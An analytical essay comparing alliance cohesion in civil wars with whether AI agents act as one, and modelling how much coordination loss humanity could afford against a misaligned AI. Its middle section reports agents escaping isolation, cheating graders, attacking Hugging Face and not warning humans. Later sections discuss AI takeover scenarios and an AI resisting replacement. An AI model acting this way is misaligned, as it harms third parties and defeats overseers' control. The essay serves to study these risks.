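In Bosnia, Bosniaks and Croats began the war in 1992 as allies against the Serbs, who soon held about 70% of the country. In 1993 the two allies fought each other even though the Serbs were still far ahead, which is surprising if groups ally in order to win. One possible explanation is that neither expected to beat the Serbs soon, while peace plans that proposed dividing Bosnia made the land the two still held worth fighting over.

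The Bosniaks and Croats made peace in March 1994 and took large areas from the Serbs in 1995. Christia's theory would predict this alliance of the two weaker sides, but the United States had pressed for it, and Croatia's army and NATO aircraft contributed to the victories. Ethnic loyalty did not hold in the northwest, where the Bosniak politician Fikret Abdić broke with his own government and fought it with Serb help.

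Both wars support Christia's claim that alliances are opportunistic. They give weaker support to the claim that groups seek the smallest winning coalition, because observers can often explain a move afterwards by changing their assumptions about how leaders judged their chances.

### Allies and enemies in the Congo

Many civil wars don't have two clear sides. *Networks in Conflict* (König, Rohner and colleagues, 2017) studies the Second Congo War, which began in 1998 and drew in several neighbouring states. It follows 80 armed groups, including government armies, until 2010. The average group had about three enemies and two to three allies, and two allies of the same group could be enemies of each other.

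In their model, each group chooses its own fighting effort, and its strength is

own effort + β × allies' effort − γ × enemies' effort.

Each group's share of the prize is its strength divided by the total strength of all groups. A group can fight less when its allies fight more, but it has to fight harder when its enemies fight more.

These reactions are hard to measure directly. Two allies may both fight more in the same year because the same enemy has attacked them or the price of a mineral has risen, which would hide any free-riding. König and colleagues therefore use changes in an ally's fighting caused by rainfall, which are close to random. Rain reduces fighting because better harvests give young men less reason to enlist and muddy roads make fighting harder. Once the analysis accounts for rain in a group's own territory, rain in an ally's territory should affect the group only by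 changing how much the ally fights.

A simple regression on the number of clashes shows no reaction to allies' fighting. A regression that uses rainfall as an instrument for clashes shows that 100 extra clashes by a group's allies reduce its own by about 11, and 100 extra clashes by its enemies increase its own by about 8. Fighting by neutral groups has no detectable effect, as the model predicts.

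In the model, these figures mean that an ally's effort is worth only about 11% as much to a group as its own. The groups could be free-riding so little because they get little from their allies' effort. In the data on interstate wars, partners' resources also seemed to count for less than a quarter as much as a state's own. The two measures are not equivalent, but neither suggests that loose allies simply add their strengths together.

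The estimates can be applied to three equal groups competing for a prize of 100.

| Relations among A, B and C | Total fighting effort |
|---|---|
| All neutral | 67 |
| All enemies | 87 |
| A and B allied, both hostile to C | 72 |
| A and B allied, both neutral towards C | 60 |

König and colleagues use the full network to simulate policies. Removing the 29 foreign groups among the 80 would cut total fighting by 27%, or by 41% if the remaining groups could then form new alliances. Arms embargoes that make it harder for a group to fight, without removing it, achieve little because other groups fight more in its place. Reconciling enemies can work much better. In some cases, total fighting would fall by much more than the amount between the two reconciled groups, because their allies and enemies would also react.

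The simulations rely on the strong assumptions that each year is a separate game and that allies' efforts are no more useful together than apart. König and colleagues also inferred many of the alliances among small groups from who had fought beside whom. Their main results hold up under many checks but are less stable when they use satellite measures of rainfall. The study is about the amount of fighting, so it can't show whether a more united side would have won.

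### Do divided movements lose, or do losing movements divide?

Defeat can split a movement, which would make division look more harmful than it is. Commanders blame one another for losses, supporters leave, and the government offers money or amnesty to whoever changes sides first. *One for All? State Violence and Insurgent Cohesion* (2023) examines armed groups between 1946 and 2008 and finds that massive state violence against a group's civilian supporters raises the risk that the group will break up.

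Negotiations can also split rebel movements. Duursma and Fliervoet (2020), in *Fueling Factionalism*, argue that factions may split off when talks begin, when leaders sign an agreement or when they start to carry it out. In Darfur, the Sudan Liberation Army broke into many factions in 2005 and 2006, partly over a peace settlement. A researcher who later finds many factions and no lasting peace could easily conclude that the factions existed before the negotiations.

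Division can also appear to prolong wars because longer wars give movements more time to split. If a movement has a 10% chance of splitting in any year, 19% of movements will have split after two years of war and 65% after ten. Long wars would then contain more divided movements even if division had no effect on how long wars last. David Cunningham's monthly data reduce this problem because they let him compare the number of veto players at a given moment with the chance that the war ends soon afterwards. Things that cause both splits and long wars, such as a foreign state that pays several rival groups, can still distort the comparison.

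Krause follows the same movement through many campaigns, which avoids comparing movements whose circumstances differed in many ways, such as the Algerian and Palestinian ones. But a movement's circumstances also change between campaigns, and a group that is already winning attracts recruits and so becomes dominant. Bakke and colleagues acknowledge that infighting itself changes how divided a movement is.

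Only the study by König and colleagues comes close to an experiment. It uses variation in rainfall, which changes how hard groups fight but not how many groups there are or who wins. None of these studies has comparable chance variation in how divided a movement is that could be used to estimate the effect of division on rebel victory, the outcome that matters most here. The link between division and longer wars is better supported than any estimate of how many wars rebels have lost because they were divided.

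## How far AI agents have acted as one

A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of the people it should serve, would probably not be a single machine with a single train of thought. Companies already run thousands of copies of a language model at once as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves over many steps. These copies form a unified side only if they behave as if one decision-maker chose how much effort each one makes. The argument that a divided humanity could withstand a cohesive AI usually assumes that they do.

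### Identical copies with separate tasks

Copies of a model share the same training, so they tend to react the same way to the same situation. They can also exchange thousands of messages a day and may need little explanation to understand one another.

Identical members can still free-ride, as the nine equal actors do in the contest models. If a developer tells each copy of an agent to pass its own test, the copies have the same kind of goal but different stakes in any joint project. Whether they free-ride then depends on how much each copy values the others' success.

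Copies also receive different instructions and information, so they may disagree about what to do even when they have the same goal. Mistakes can spread between them. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) finds that agents build on one another's outputs in cascades, a few of which grow very large, and notes that adding agents can make a group's results worse. Models from different developers may also have different goals.

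### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity problems. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

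Nearly all the agents that could have joined the attack did. Of 533 agents that were already in contact with the others at least four hours before it began, over 90% took part. Roughly 500 agents stayed out, but at most about 50 of them were from this group. Most of the rest had probably stopped running by the time of the attack or made contact too late.

Agents that were not attacking Hugging Face mostly worked on other ways to cheat on the test, and a few concentrated on their own problems. At least one refused to join because it judged the attack malicious. Another took part but would not restart or delete the company's machines. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explanatory website, counts at least 20 agents that questioned whether to take part in the attack or other cheating, and three that considered warning humans. The investigators found no evidence that any agent tried to warn them.

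### Common interest or loyalty

Many of the agents had problems that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored their answers. They hoped to find information about that program at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents had written down around the time they joined, allowing several per agent.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
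|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Common interest explains more of this than loyalty does. Almost every agent wanted something that could help with its own test, but only about a fifth mentioned helping others. A general way to fool the scoring program would have been a public prize, since any number of agents could have used it.

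In theory, such a prize should encourage free-riding, especially when one agent's discovery is enough for everyone. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any, although agents preferred work that also helped with their own tasks. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances and benefit only the others. One agent wrote that it "should obey collective". Andrew Hall, a researcher at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, called this collective focus one of the most striking parts of the findings, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

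The agents that made these sacrifices often had little to lose. A leading agent appointed recruiters to look for volunteers that had almost used up their computing budgets, and many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances. The recruiters sometimes pressed them hard. At least one agent with a very large remaining budget also agreed, but another abandoned its experiment because the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit to the group.

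### How well the agents worked together

The agents quickly developed a division of labour. The leading agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and other agents often passed on parts of their work. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the leading agent. The agents also agreed on rules for pausing work and vetoing plans. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, even with much more time.

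Coordination also broke down at times. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead. Another complained that somebody had changed shared files despite its order to leave them alone. After a case of accidental impersonation, some agents began to sign their messages so that others could verify the sender, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

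Their most wasteful mistake was one they shared. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the problems. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got their answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version had no such check, so the group spent most of its effort, including the attack, on an obstacle that did not exist. The mistake was hard to correct because agents stopped running once they submitted an answer, so they could not easily report back on whether it had passed.

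### How far to trust this account

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. They warn that the model's summaries may exaggerate how well the agents under investigation coordinated. They did not notice the model lying, but are not confident they would have. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage by these AI assistants, but expects this will probably change in future investigations.

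The transcripts also come only from agents that made contact with the others, a small minority of those OpenAI was running. Agents that looked for ways to cheat were more likely to make contact, so the rest might have been less willing to join. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in some cases. If so, developers may be able to make their agents less cohesive by training them differently.

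In September, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) described another such incident, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's wrote about 18,000 posts on public websites. The agents had a timed task that involved looking up information online, and they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. Von Arx and colleagues think these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face. The researchers could see the posts but not the agents' private reasoning, so the motives are less clear. Sharing an answer is also a much smaller sacrifice for an agent than risking its own task, which makes this weaker evidence of loyalty.

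### Cooperation in games

A public goods game is a more direct test of whether agents put the group first. Each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three agents play the game repeatedly, and the experimenters multiply the contributions by 1.1, 2 or 2.9. If they double the pot and split it equally, a contribution of 1 brings the group 2 but returns only 0.67 to the contributor, so each agent has reason to free-ride.

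*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) concludes that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, become free-riders in public goods games. The agents in the Hugging Face attack also reasoned in writing but showed no obvious free-riding. This may be because a public goods game sets an agent's own payoff directly against the group's, whereas the agents in the attack could usually help themselves and the others with the same work.

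Another experiment found much more cooperation. In *Same Method, Different Task* (November 2026), 540 agents decided how much to extract. Almost all fell into the same cooperative type: 92% of agents running Anthropic's Claude, 95% running Amazon's Nova and all running Meta's Llama. People vary much more, and some free-ride.

The agents cooperated even when it benefited no one. For 141 of them, high extraction was the only way to stay solvent and would not have harmed anyone else. None extracted the maximum, and between 22% and 32% became insolvent. The paper suggests that the agents may have been following a cooperative script instead of responding to the payoffs, but this was a pilot study that could not rule out other explanations. If they were following a script, their cooperation is weak evidence of how a system that pursues a goal of its own would behave.

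### Failures in joint tasks

Agents that share a goal may still cooperate badly. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 30 kinds of computing task to groups of 2 to 100 agents. They divided the data for each task among the agents in a group, who had to exchange information to find the answer. Each group consisted of copies of the same model. Average success rates were 37% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 17% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

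Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single copy, which shows how much the groups lost by dividing the work. For GPT-OSS-120B, the table gives each group's success rate as a percentage of the single copy's. This percentage is similar to a usable share, but it measures success instead of strength.

| Number of agents | One agent can combine the results | Agents mainly need their neighbours' data | Any agent may need data from any other |
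|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 69% | 51% |
| 10 | 67% | 30% | 15% |
| 50 | 54% | 20% | 0% |
| 100 | 50% | 38% | 0% |

The agents often collected enough information but failed to combine it correctly. In one run with 100 agents, 86 settled on the same answer, while the other 14 submitted 11 different answers. Many agents also answered before hearing from enough of the others. On the hardest tasks, groups did worse when a leader emerged, because the leader could not handle all the data.

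AI agents can find it difficult to agree even on a number. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) gave each agent a random number and up to 50 rounds for the group to settle on one of them. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. In 600 runs without saboteurs, the groups reached a valid agreement only 41.6% of the time. The rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded 67.4% of the time, and Qwen3-8B 15.8%.

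Mentioning in the instructions for Qwen3-14B that saboteurs might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were no saboteurs in either case. Adding even one real saboteur to a group of eight made agreement much less likely. Saboteurs mostly prevented agreement and rarely led the group to a wrong number.

Practical systems have similar problems. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues tested seven popular multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks and often found little improvement over a single agent, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026). *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites failure rates of 41% to 87% from the same work and attributes most of the failures to poor coordination.

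The agents in the attack on Hugging Face were more capable than the models in these experiments, and they had an easier kind of joint task. In Silo-Bench, a group fully succeeds only if every member submits the right answer, much like the weakest-link rule. In the attack, hundreds of agents could fail as long as one found a way in and told the others, as under the best-shot rule. A group of AI agents may therefore be very good at searching for a weakness but much less reliable at work that every member has to get right.

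### Copies of one model and mixtures

Liu et al. and Berdoz et al. used copies of a single model in each group, so their results cannot show whether groups that mix different models cooperate less. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares groups of copies with groups in which each agent runs a different model, but it measures the variety of their research ideas, not their willingness to work for one another.

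About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models cooperated despite their differences. GPT-5.6 Sol's share was higher, at about 10%, among transcripts from agents that had made contact. It may have been less inclined to join the attack, or its copies may have been running at different times. Both models came from the same developer, so the case provides little evidence about whether models from rival companies would work together.

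The extraction experiment gives some reason to think AI agents might act as one, since models from three companies behaved similarly. But similar behavior doesn't imply a common goal, because two models that are each trying to control the same resources could behave identically and still be rivals.

### Long-term goals and conflicting interests

The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test, and most ran for no more than a few days. One agent's success did not reduce another's, and they had no spoils to divide afterwards. Nobody offered some of them better terms for abandoning or informing on the others. The incident therefore did not test their unity against the pressures that most often split human coalitions.

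A more capable AI with long-term goals might face such tests. If all its copies wanted the same future for the world and did not care which of them brought it about, they would have no reason to free-ride or quarrel. If each copy instead cared about its own survival or power, the prize of victory would be partly private, and the copies might hold back effort or arm against one another, as human allies do. Copies that start with the same goals could also come to want different things if they learn from different experiences over months or years.

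Greater ability could make agents more or less likely to act as one. More capable agents would probably make fewer of the mistakes that ruined the joint tasks, and they might find ways to make binding promises to one another. But they might also be better at noticing where their interests differ. In the experiments on agreement, agents using the larger model coordinated better, but they had nothing to gain by disagreeing.

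## How much coordination loss humanity could afford

If the copies of a misaligned AI did act as one, they would at first control very little compared with the people, companies and governments they opposed. Opponents with that large an advantage can waste much of their strength and still win. How much they can waste depends on how large their advantage is, how decisive the conflict is and how well the AI uses what it has.

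### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. If humans split into 99 groups, and each group gains influence as effectively as the AI, then by the symmetry in Taylor's second theorem each should end up with as much influence as the AI. Humans would keep, on average, 99% of long-term influence.

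The argument requires that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence, a group of humans with similar resources has a similar strategy that would gain them about as much influence. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, after a term from game theory. He adds that the influence must be flexible, so that people can decide later what to do with it, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

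He takes the assumption seriously mainly because some resources are useful for almost any goal. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and an AI that serves its owners could both begin by making money, differing only in whose bank account it went into.

Christiano regards the assumption as a plausible default but lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may learn to build smart AIs without learning to make them do what people want. Humans could then own 99% of the computers and still have no planner on their side as good as the AI.

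Another item on the list is that AIs may have goals that are easy to state, which would make it easier for them to agree on a compromise and work together. They could then form a very efficient coalition with 1% of the resources, while humans failed to form 99 others to match it. Christiano did not expect this to be a big problem, because he thought people who want flexible influence already have reasonable ways to coordinate.

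Several other problems would hurt humanity even if it were under a single command. Humans need food, air and ecosystems, so an AI could threaten them with a plague, and they might have no equally good threat to make in return. It could also persuade people to want different things. A minority that doesn't mind destruction could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, and a majority that wants to live can't make the same threat. Christiano could imagine this last problem being a big deal.

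People also care about things other than long-term influence. If the AI spends everything it has on influence and humans spend only a tenth of what they have, he notes, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. This has the same effect as a usable share of 10% for humans, even without any coordination failure.

### Objections and replies

In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, asked how an AI that relies on its users for long-term planning could compete with one that plans better than any human. Christiano replied that if the users expect other agents' resources to be more useful than their own, their AI should gather the same kind. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. A player may see that the opponent is taking better positions, but can't match them without handing every decision to a machine that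 plays only to win. People who want to stay in control of their AI may not be willing to do that.

Dai also doubted that coordination would become easy in the long run. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that Taylor's theorem assumes a fixed total, which leaves out public goods such as avoiding extinction. A small group has less reason to contribute to these than a large one but benefits just as much, so it may end up with more than its share. In this case the AI would free-ride on the human majority, provided it also wanted to avoid whatever might destroy the world.

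One later critic called the assumption almost completely false. The critic argued that an AI could use wars, pandemics and food shortages against humans much more easily than humans could use them against the AI, and that humans would bicker and follow laws and customs that the AI could ignore. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, was more sympathetic. He expected humans to keep their 99% if they had solved alignment and weren't fighting among themselves, but he was unsure how the world would reach that position. He usually worried about scenarios in which alignment had failed, and in those he expected unaligned AIs to get most of the resources.

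Twenty-three readers estimated the probability that the assumption is close enough to the truth to act on. Their answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%. The group was small and self-selected, so the answers mostly show that informed readers disagree.

In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two reasons why good values might lose. Some competition, such as an arms race, leaves everyone worse off, so every side has reason to coordinate to avoid it. In other cases, holding certain values is itself an advantage, as with "locust-like" values, which favour consuming resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which nobody who wanted to use the galaxy would do. Better coordination among people with good values would not remove this disadvantage, though it might help them stop the locusts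 early. One commenter thought it about 80% likely that defenders will have the advantage in space, and therefore put the expected loss from unrestrained locusts at only about 20% of the future's value.

### The break-even share

There seems to be no published estimate of how much of its strength humanity could use against an AI. The ratio form can at least show how much it would need. Suppose humans have R times the AI's resources, a usable share of s, and the conflict has a decisiveness of m. Their odds of winning are then

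(sR)^m.

The odds are even when s = 1/R, whatever the value of m. The table gives the usable share humans need for several chances of winning. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has measured R, s or m for such a conflict.

| Human resources for each unit the AI has | 50% chance | 90% chance, m = 1 | 90% chance, m = 2 | 99% chance, m = 1 | 99% chance, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
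| 99 | 1% | 9% | 3% | 100% | 10% |
| 9 | 11% | 100% | 33% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 3 | 33% | Impossible | 100% | Impossible | Impossible |

With 99 times the AI's resources, humans could lose almost 99% of their strength to poor coordination and still have an even chance of winning, though that would be a terrible result for a side that started with 99% of the resources. To keep the 99% that Christiano hoped for, they can't lose any strength when the conflict's decisiveness, m, is 1. At m = 2 they can lose 90%, because a more decisive conflict magnifies their remaining lead. At m = 0.5, even perfect coordination would give them only a 91% chance of winning.

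How much coordination loss humanity could tolerate also depends on whether the formula gives a chance of winning or a share of the prize. With R = 99, m = 1 and a usable share of 10%, it gives 91%. If this is a share of the prize, humans get 91% of the future instead of the 99% they would get with perfect coordination. If it is a chance of survival, the risk of extinction rises from 1% to 9%.

### Which losses could erase a majority

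The table below applies the losses from earlier models to coalitions of 3 and 99 equal members, each as strong as the AI, with m = 1. For members who fight one at a time under the square law, it uses the number of soldiers a unified enemy would need to match them, N/√k. In the borders row, the AI gets one attempt.

| Source of loss | Chance that 3 members win | Chance that 99 members win |
|---|---|---|
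| None (public prize, one command) | 75% | 99% |
| Free-riding, public prize, quadratic costs | 63% | 91% |
| Fighting one at a time, square law | 63% | 91% |
| Free-riding, public prize, linear costs | 50% | 50% |
| A border for each member, and one breach is enough | 50% | 50% |
| Private prize, equal split, quadratic costs | 50% | 50% |
| Private prize, equal split, linear costs | 25% | 1% |
| Private prize, winners fight over it, linear costs | 10% | 0.01% |

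Separate defeat and free-riding with quadratic costs only reduce a large coalition's advantage. Each lowers the odds to the square root of the number of members, so a larger coalition still does better than a small one. The harm from separate defeat also depends on how many parts the coalition is split into. An AI could cancel a 3-to-1 disadvantage by fighting humanity in nine equal parts, one after another, but it would have to fight 9,801 parts this way to cancel a 99-to-1 disadvantage.

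The other losses can erase the advantage completely. In these models, adding members then does nothing for the coalition or makes things worse.

The last three rows probably matter least in a war for survival, because survival is mostly a public prize. Suppose each of the 99 members values survival at 100, and victory also brings spoils worth 100 in total, which they split equally. Each then values victory at about 101, so the spoils barely change their incentive. A quarrel over the spoils would matter only if members expected it to take away much of what they had saved.

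The 50% for free-riding with linear costs assumes that the AI can keep raising its effort. If it has only one unit to spend and spends all of it, a coalition whose members each value survival at v times their own resources puts in a total of

√v − 1

units, as long as they have that much. The odds are even if v is 4. They rise to 9 to 1 if v is 100, and the 99 members commit everything if v is 10,000. Free-riding therefore erases the majority's advantage only if its members think little is at stake.

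The remaining problem is defending the borders. If the AI needs to succeed in only one place, such as a single laboratory that can make a deadly virus, extra members give the AI more places to try. Making members more willing to contribute would not solve this unless some of their effort went to the weakest places.

Coordination losses that are tolerable separately can be too large together. Free-riding with quadratic costs leaves the 99 members with about a tenth of their strength, and so does fighting one at a time. If both happen and the losses multiply, the members keep about 1% of their strength and have an even chance of beating the AI. The losses may not multiply, though, because a member who has to face the AI alone gains nothing by leaving the work to others and would probably try harder.

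### A better, faster or less united AI

The break-even share also depends on the AI. Let q be how much more effective each unit of the AI's resources is than a human unit, and let u be the AI's own usable share. The odds are even when

s = qu / R.

With R = 99, humans need a usable share of 10% for even odds against an AI that is ten times as effective per unit, and a third against one that is 33 times as effective. If the AI is more than 99 times as effective, humans have worse than even odds even with perfect coordination. If the AI can use only half of its strength, as the groups of 100 agents did on the easiest tasks in Silo-Bench, humans need half the usable share, and perfect coordination gives them at least even odds against an AI up to 198 times as effective.

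In a battle that follows the square law, an AI whose units are 100 times as effective can make up for being outnumbered by at most ten to one, so humans would again need about 10%.

Failure to solve alignment would mainly affect q. People would have to plan and fight without AIs they could trust, while the AI could use all its abilities. This might matter much more than coordination, since the formula allows q to be in the thousands.

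The AI may also grow faster. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of two investors, one who triples their money every year and one who only doubles it. The faster investor ends up with almost all the wealth. The slower one could keep up by copying the other's methods, but may not be able to work them out, or may lack the engineers to carry them out. Humans could be unable to copy an AI's methods for both reasons.

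If the AI's resources grow by a factor of g each year relative to those of humans, it reaches even odds after

ln(sR) / ln(g)

years. The table uses R = 99.

| AI's yearly growth relative to humans (g) | Years to even odds, full strength usable | Years to even odds, 10% usable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (it triples while they double) | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If humans waste 90% of their strength, they have half as much time. That leaves several years to notice the danger and respond if the AI grows slowly, but only one year if it grows fast, which might be too short for governments to agree on anything. A divided side that acts early can do better than a united one that waits. At g = 2, humans with a usable share of 10% have odds of 5 to 1 if they act after one year, while a perfectly coordinated humanity that waits five years has odds of only 3 to 1.

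### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that both sides know they are in a conflict. Another reader of Christiano's essay objected that an AI with 1% of the resources could hide and then try to wipe out humanity in a single strike. Humans can't copy this strategy against an enemy they don't know exists. Suppose that such a strike has a 30% chance of succeeding before anyone responds, and that R = 99 and m = 1 if it fails. Humans then survive 69% of the time with perfect coordination and 64% of the time with a usable share of 10%. Most of the danger in this example comes from surprise, so better detection would help more than better coordination.

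It also covers only one contest. If copies of the AI can survive a defeat and try again later, humans may have to win every time. With the same R and m, humans survive ten independent contests 90% of the time at full strength but only 38% of the time at a tenth of it, so a coordination loss that looks tolerable in one contest can be disastrous over ten. This depends on human defeat being final and the AI's defeat being temporary. If both sides could recover and the side that won most contests won overall, repetition would favour humans, as it favours the stronger side in a war of 25 battles.

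Finally, some people may side with the AI because it pays or persuades them, or because they expect it to win. Their resources then count twice, since humanity loses them and the AI gains them.

| Share of all resources that switches to the AI | Human resources for each unit the AI has |
|---|---|
| None | 99 |
| 1% | 49 |
| 10% | 8.1 |
| 25% | 2.8 |
| 49% | 1 |

If people who control a tenth of the world's resources switch sides, humanity is worse off than if it kept everyone on its side but wasted 90% of its strength. Some people may switch by accident. In his replies to Dai, Christiano said he was particularly concerned that people would give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

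By the same calculation, humanity would gain if part of the AI's side defected to it, but the AI's side is much smaller, so there is less to gain. If half of the AI's copies defected, the ratio would rise only from 99 to 199.

### When humanity is a single player

The models so far assume that the two sides are already fighting. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask whether they would start. In their model, humanity, treated as one player, and a misaligned AI each decide whether to attack the other or leave it alone. The AI is moderately powerful, so either side could win by striking first.

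The table shows the payoffs in their base model and in a later extension where humans and the AI depend heavily on each other's work. The numbers only illustrate which outcomes each side prefers.

| Outcome | Base model (humans / AI) | Deep economic dependence (humans / AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 500 / 500 |
| Only humans attack | 5,000 / 0 | 2,000 / 0 |
| Only the AI attacks | 0 / 5,000 | 0 / 3,000 |
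| Neither attacks | 3,000 / 3,000 | 4,000 / 4,000 |

The base model is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes the two sides into this position. The AI is a company's property, and the company would want to replace an AI that shares 40% of its goals if it could have one that shares 80%. The AI can expect this, so it has reason to resist.

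They propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. A promise not to destroy each other would be worthless, because if either side broke it, nobody would be left to sue. But courts could enforce billions of small trades, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease, and both sides would lose future trades by going to war. With the payoffs above, peace becomes an equilibrium once trade makes it worth more than 5,000 to each side. Mutual attack would remain an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

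The same two equilibria exist when economic dependence is deep. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar game as a security dilemma, in which each side may attack out of fear that the other will. It also finds that conflict is the only equilibrium if the AI does at least as well from confrontation as from staying peaceful.

The extension of Salib and Goldstein's model also replaces humanity with a single AI company or a single state, but every version has only two players. A simple calculation shows why the number of players may matter. With deep economic dependence, the AI does better by staying peaceful as long as it thinks the chance of a human attack is below two-thirds. Suppose any of n human actors could launch the attack, and each does so independently with the same probability.

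| Number of human actors that could attack | Highest probability of attack by each at which the AI stays peaceful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 9 | 11% |
| 99 | 1.1% |
| 195 | 0.6% |

A divided humanity may therefore find it harder both to keep the peace and to win a war. One reckless government can ruin a peace that the other 194 want, and a contract between the AI and one company does not stop another company from trying to shut the AI down. The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that an attack by one actor does as much damage as an attack by all of them. An AI that could tell its attackers apart might also fight only the reckless government and keep trading with the rest.

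Coordination loss can also make war more tempting for the AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a bargain between the human population and the AI population, each with its own losses from conflict. If the AI loses nothing from conflict, it can refuse any deal that gives it less than it would get without humans. A divided humanity could probably inflict smaller losses on the AI. In the version with deep economic dependence, suppose the AI gets 2,000 instead of 500 when both sides attack, because the human response is disorganised. The AI then stays peaceful only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below one-third. With nine human actors, each would have to attack with a probability below 4.4%, compared with 11% when the AI gets 500.
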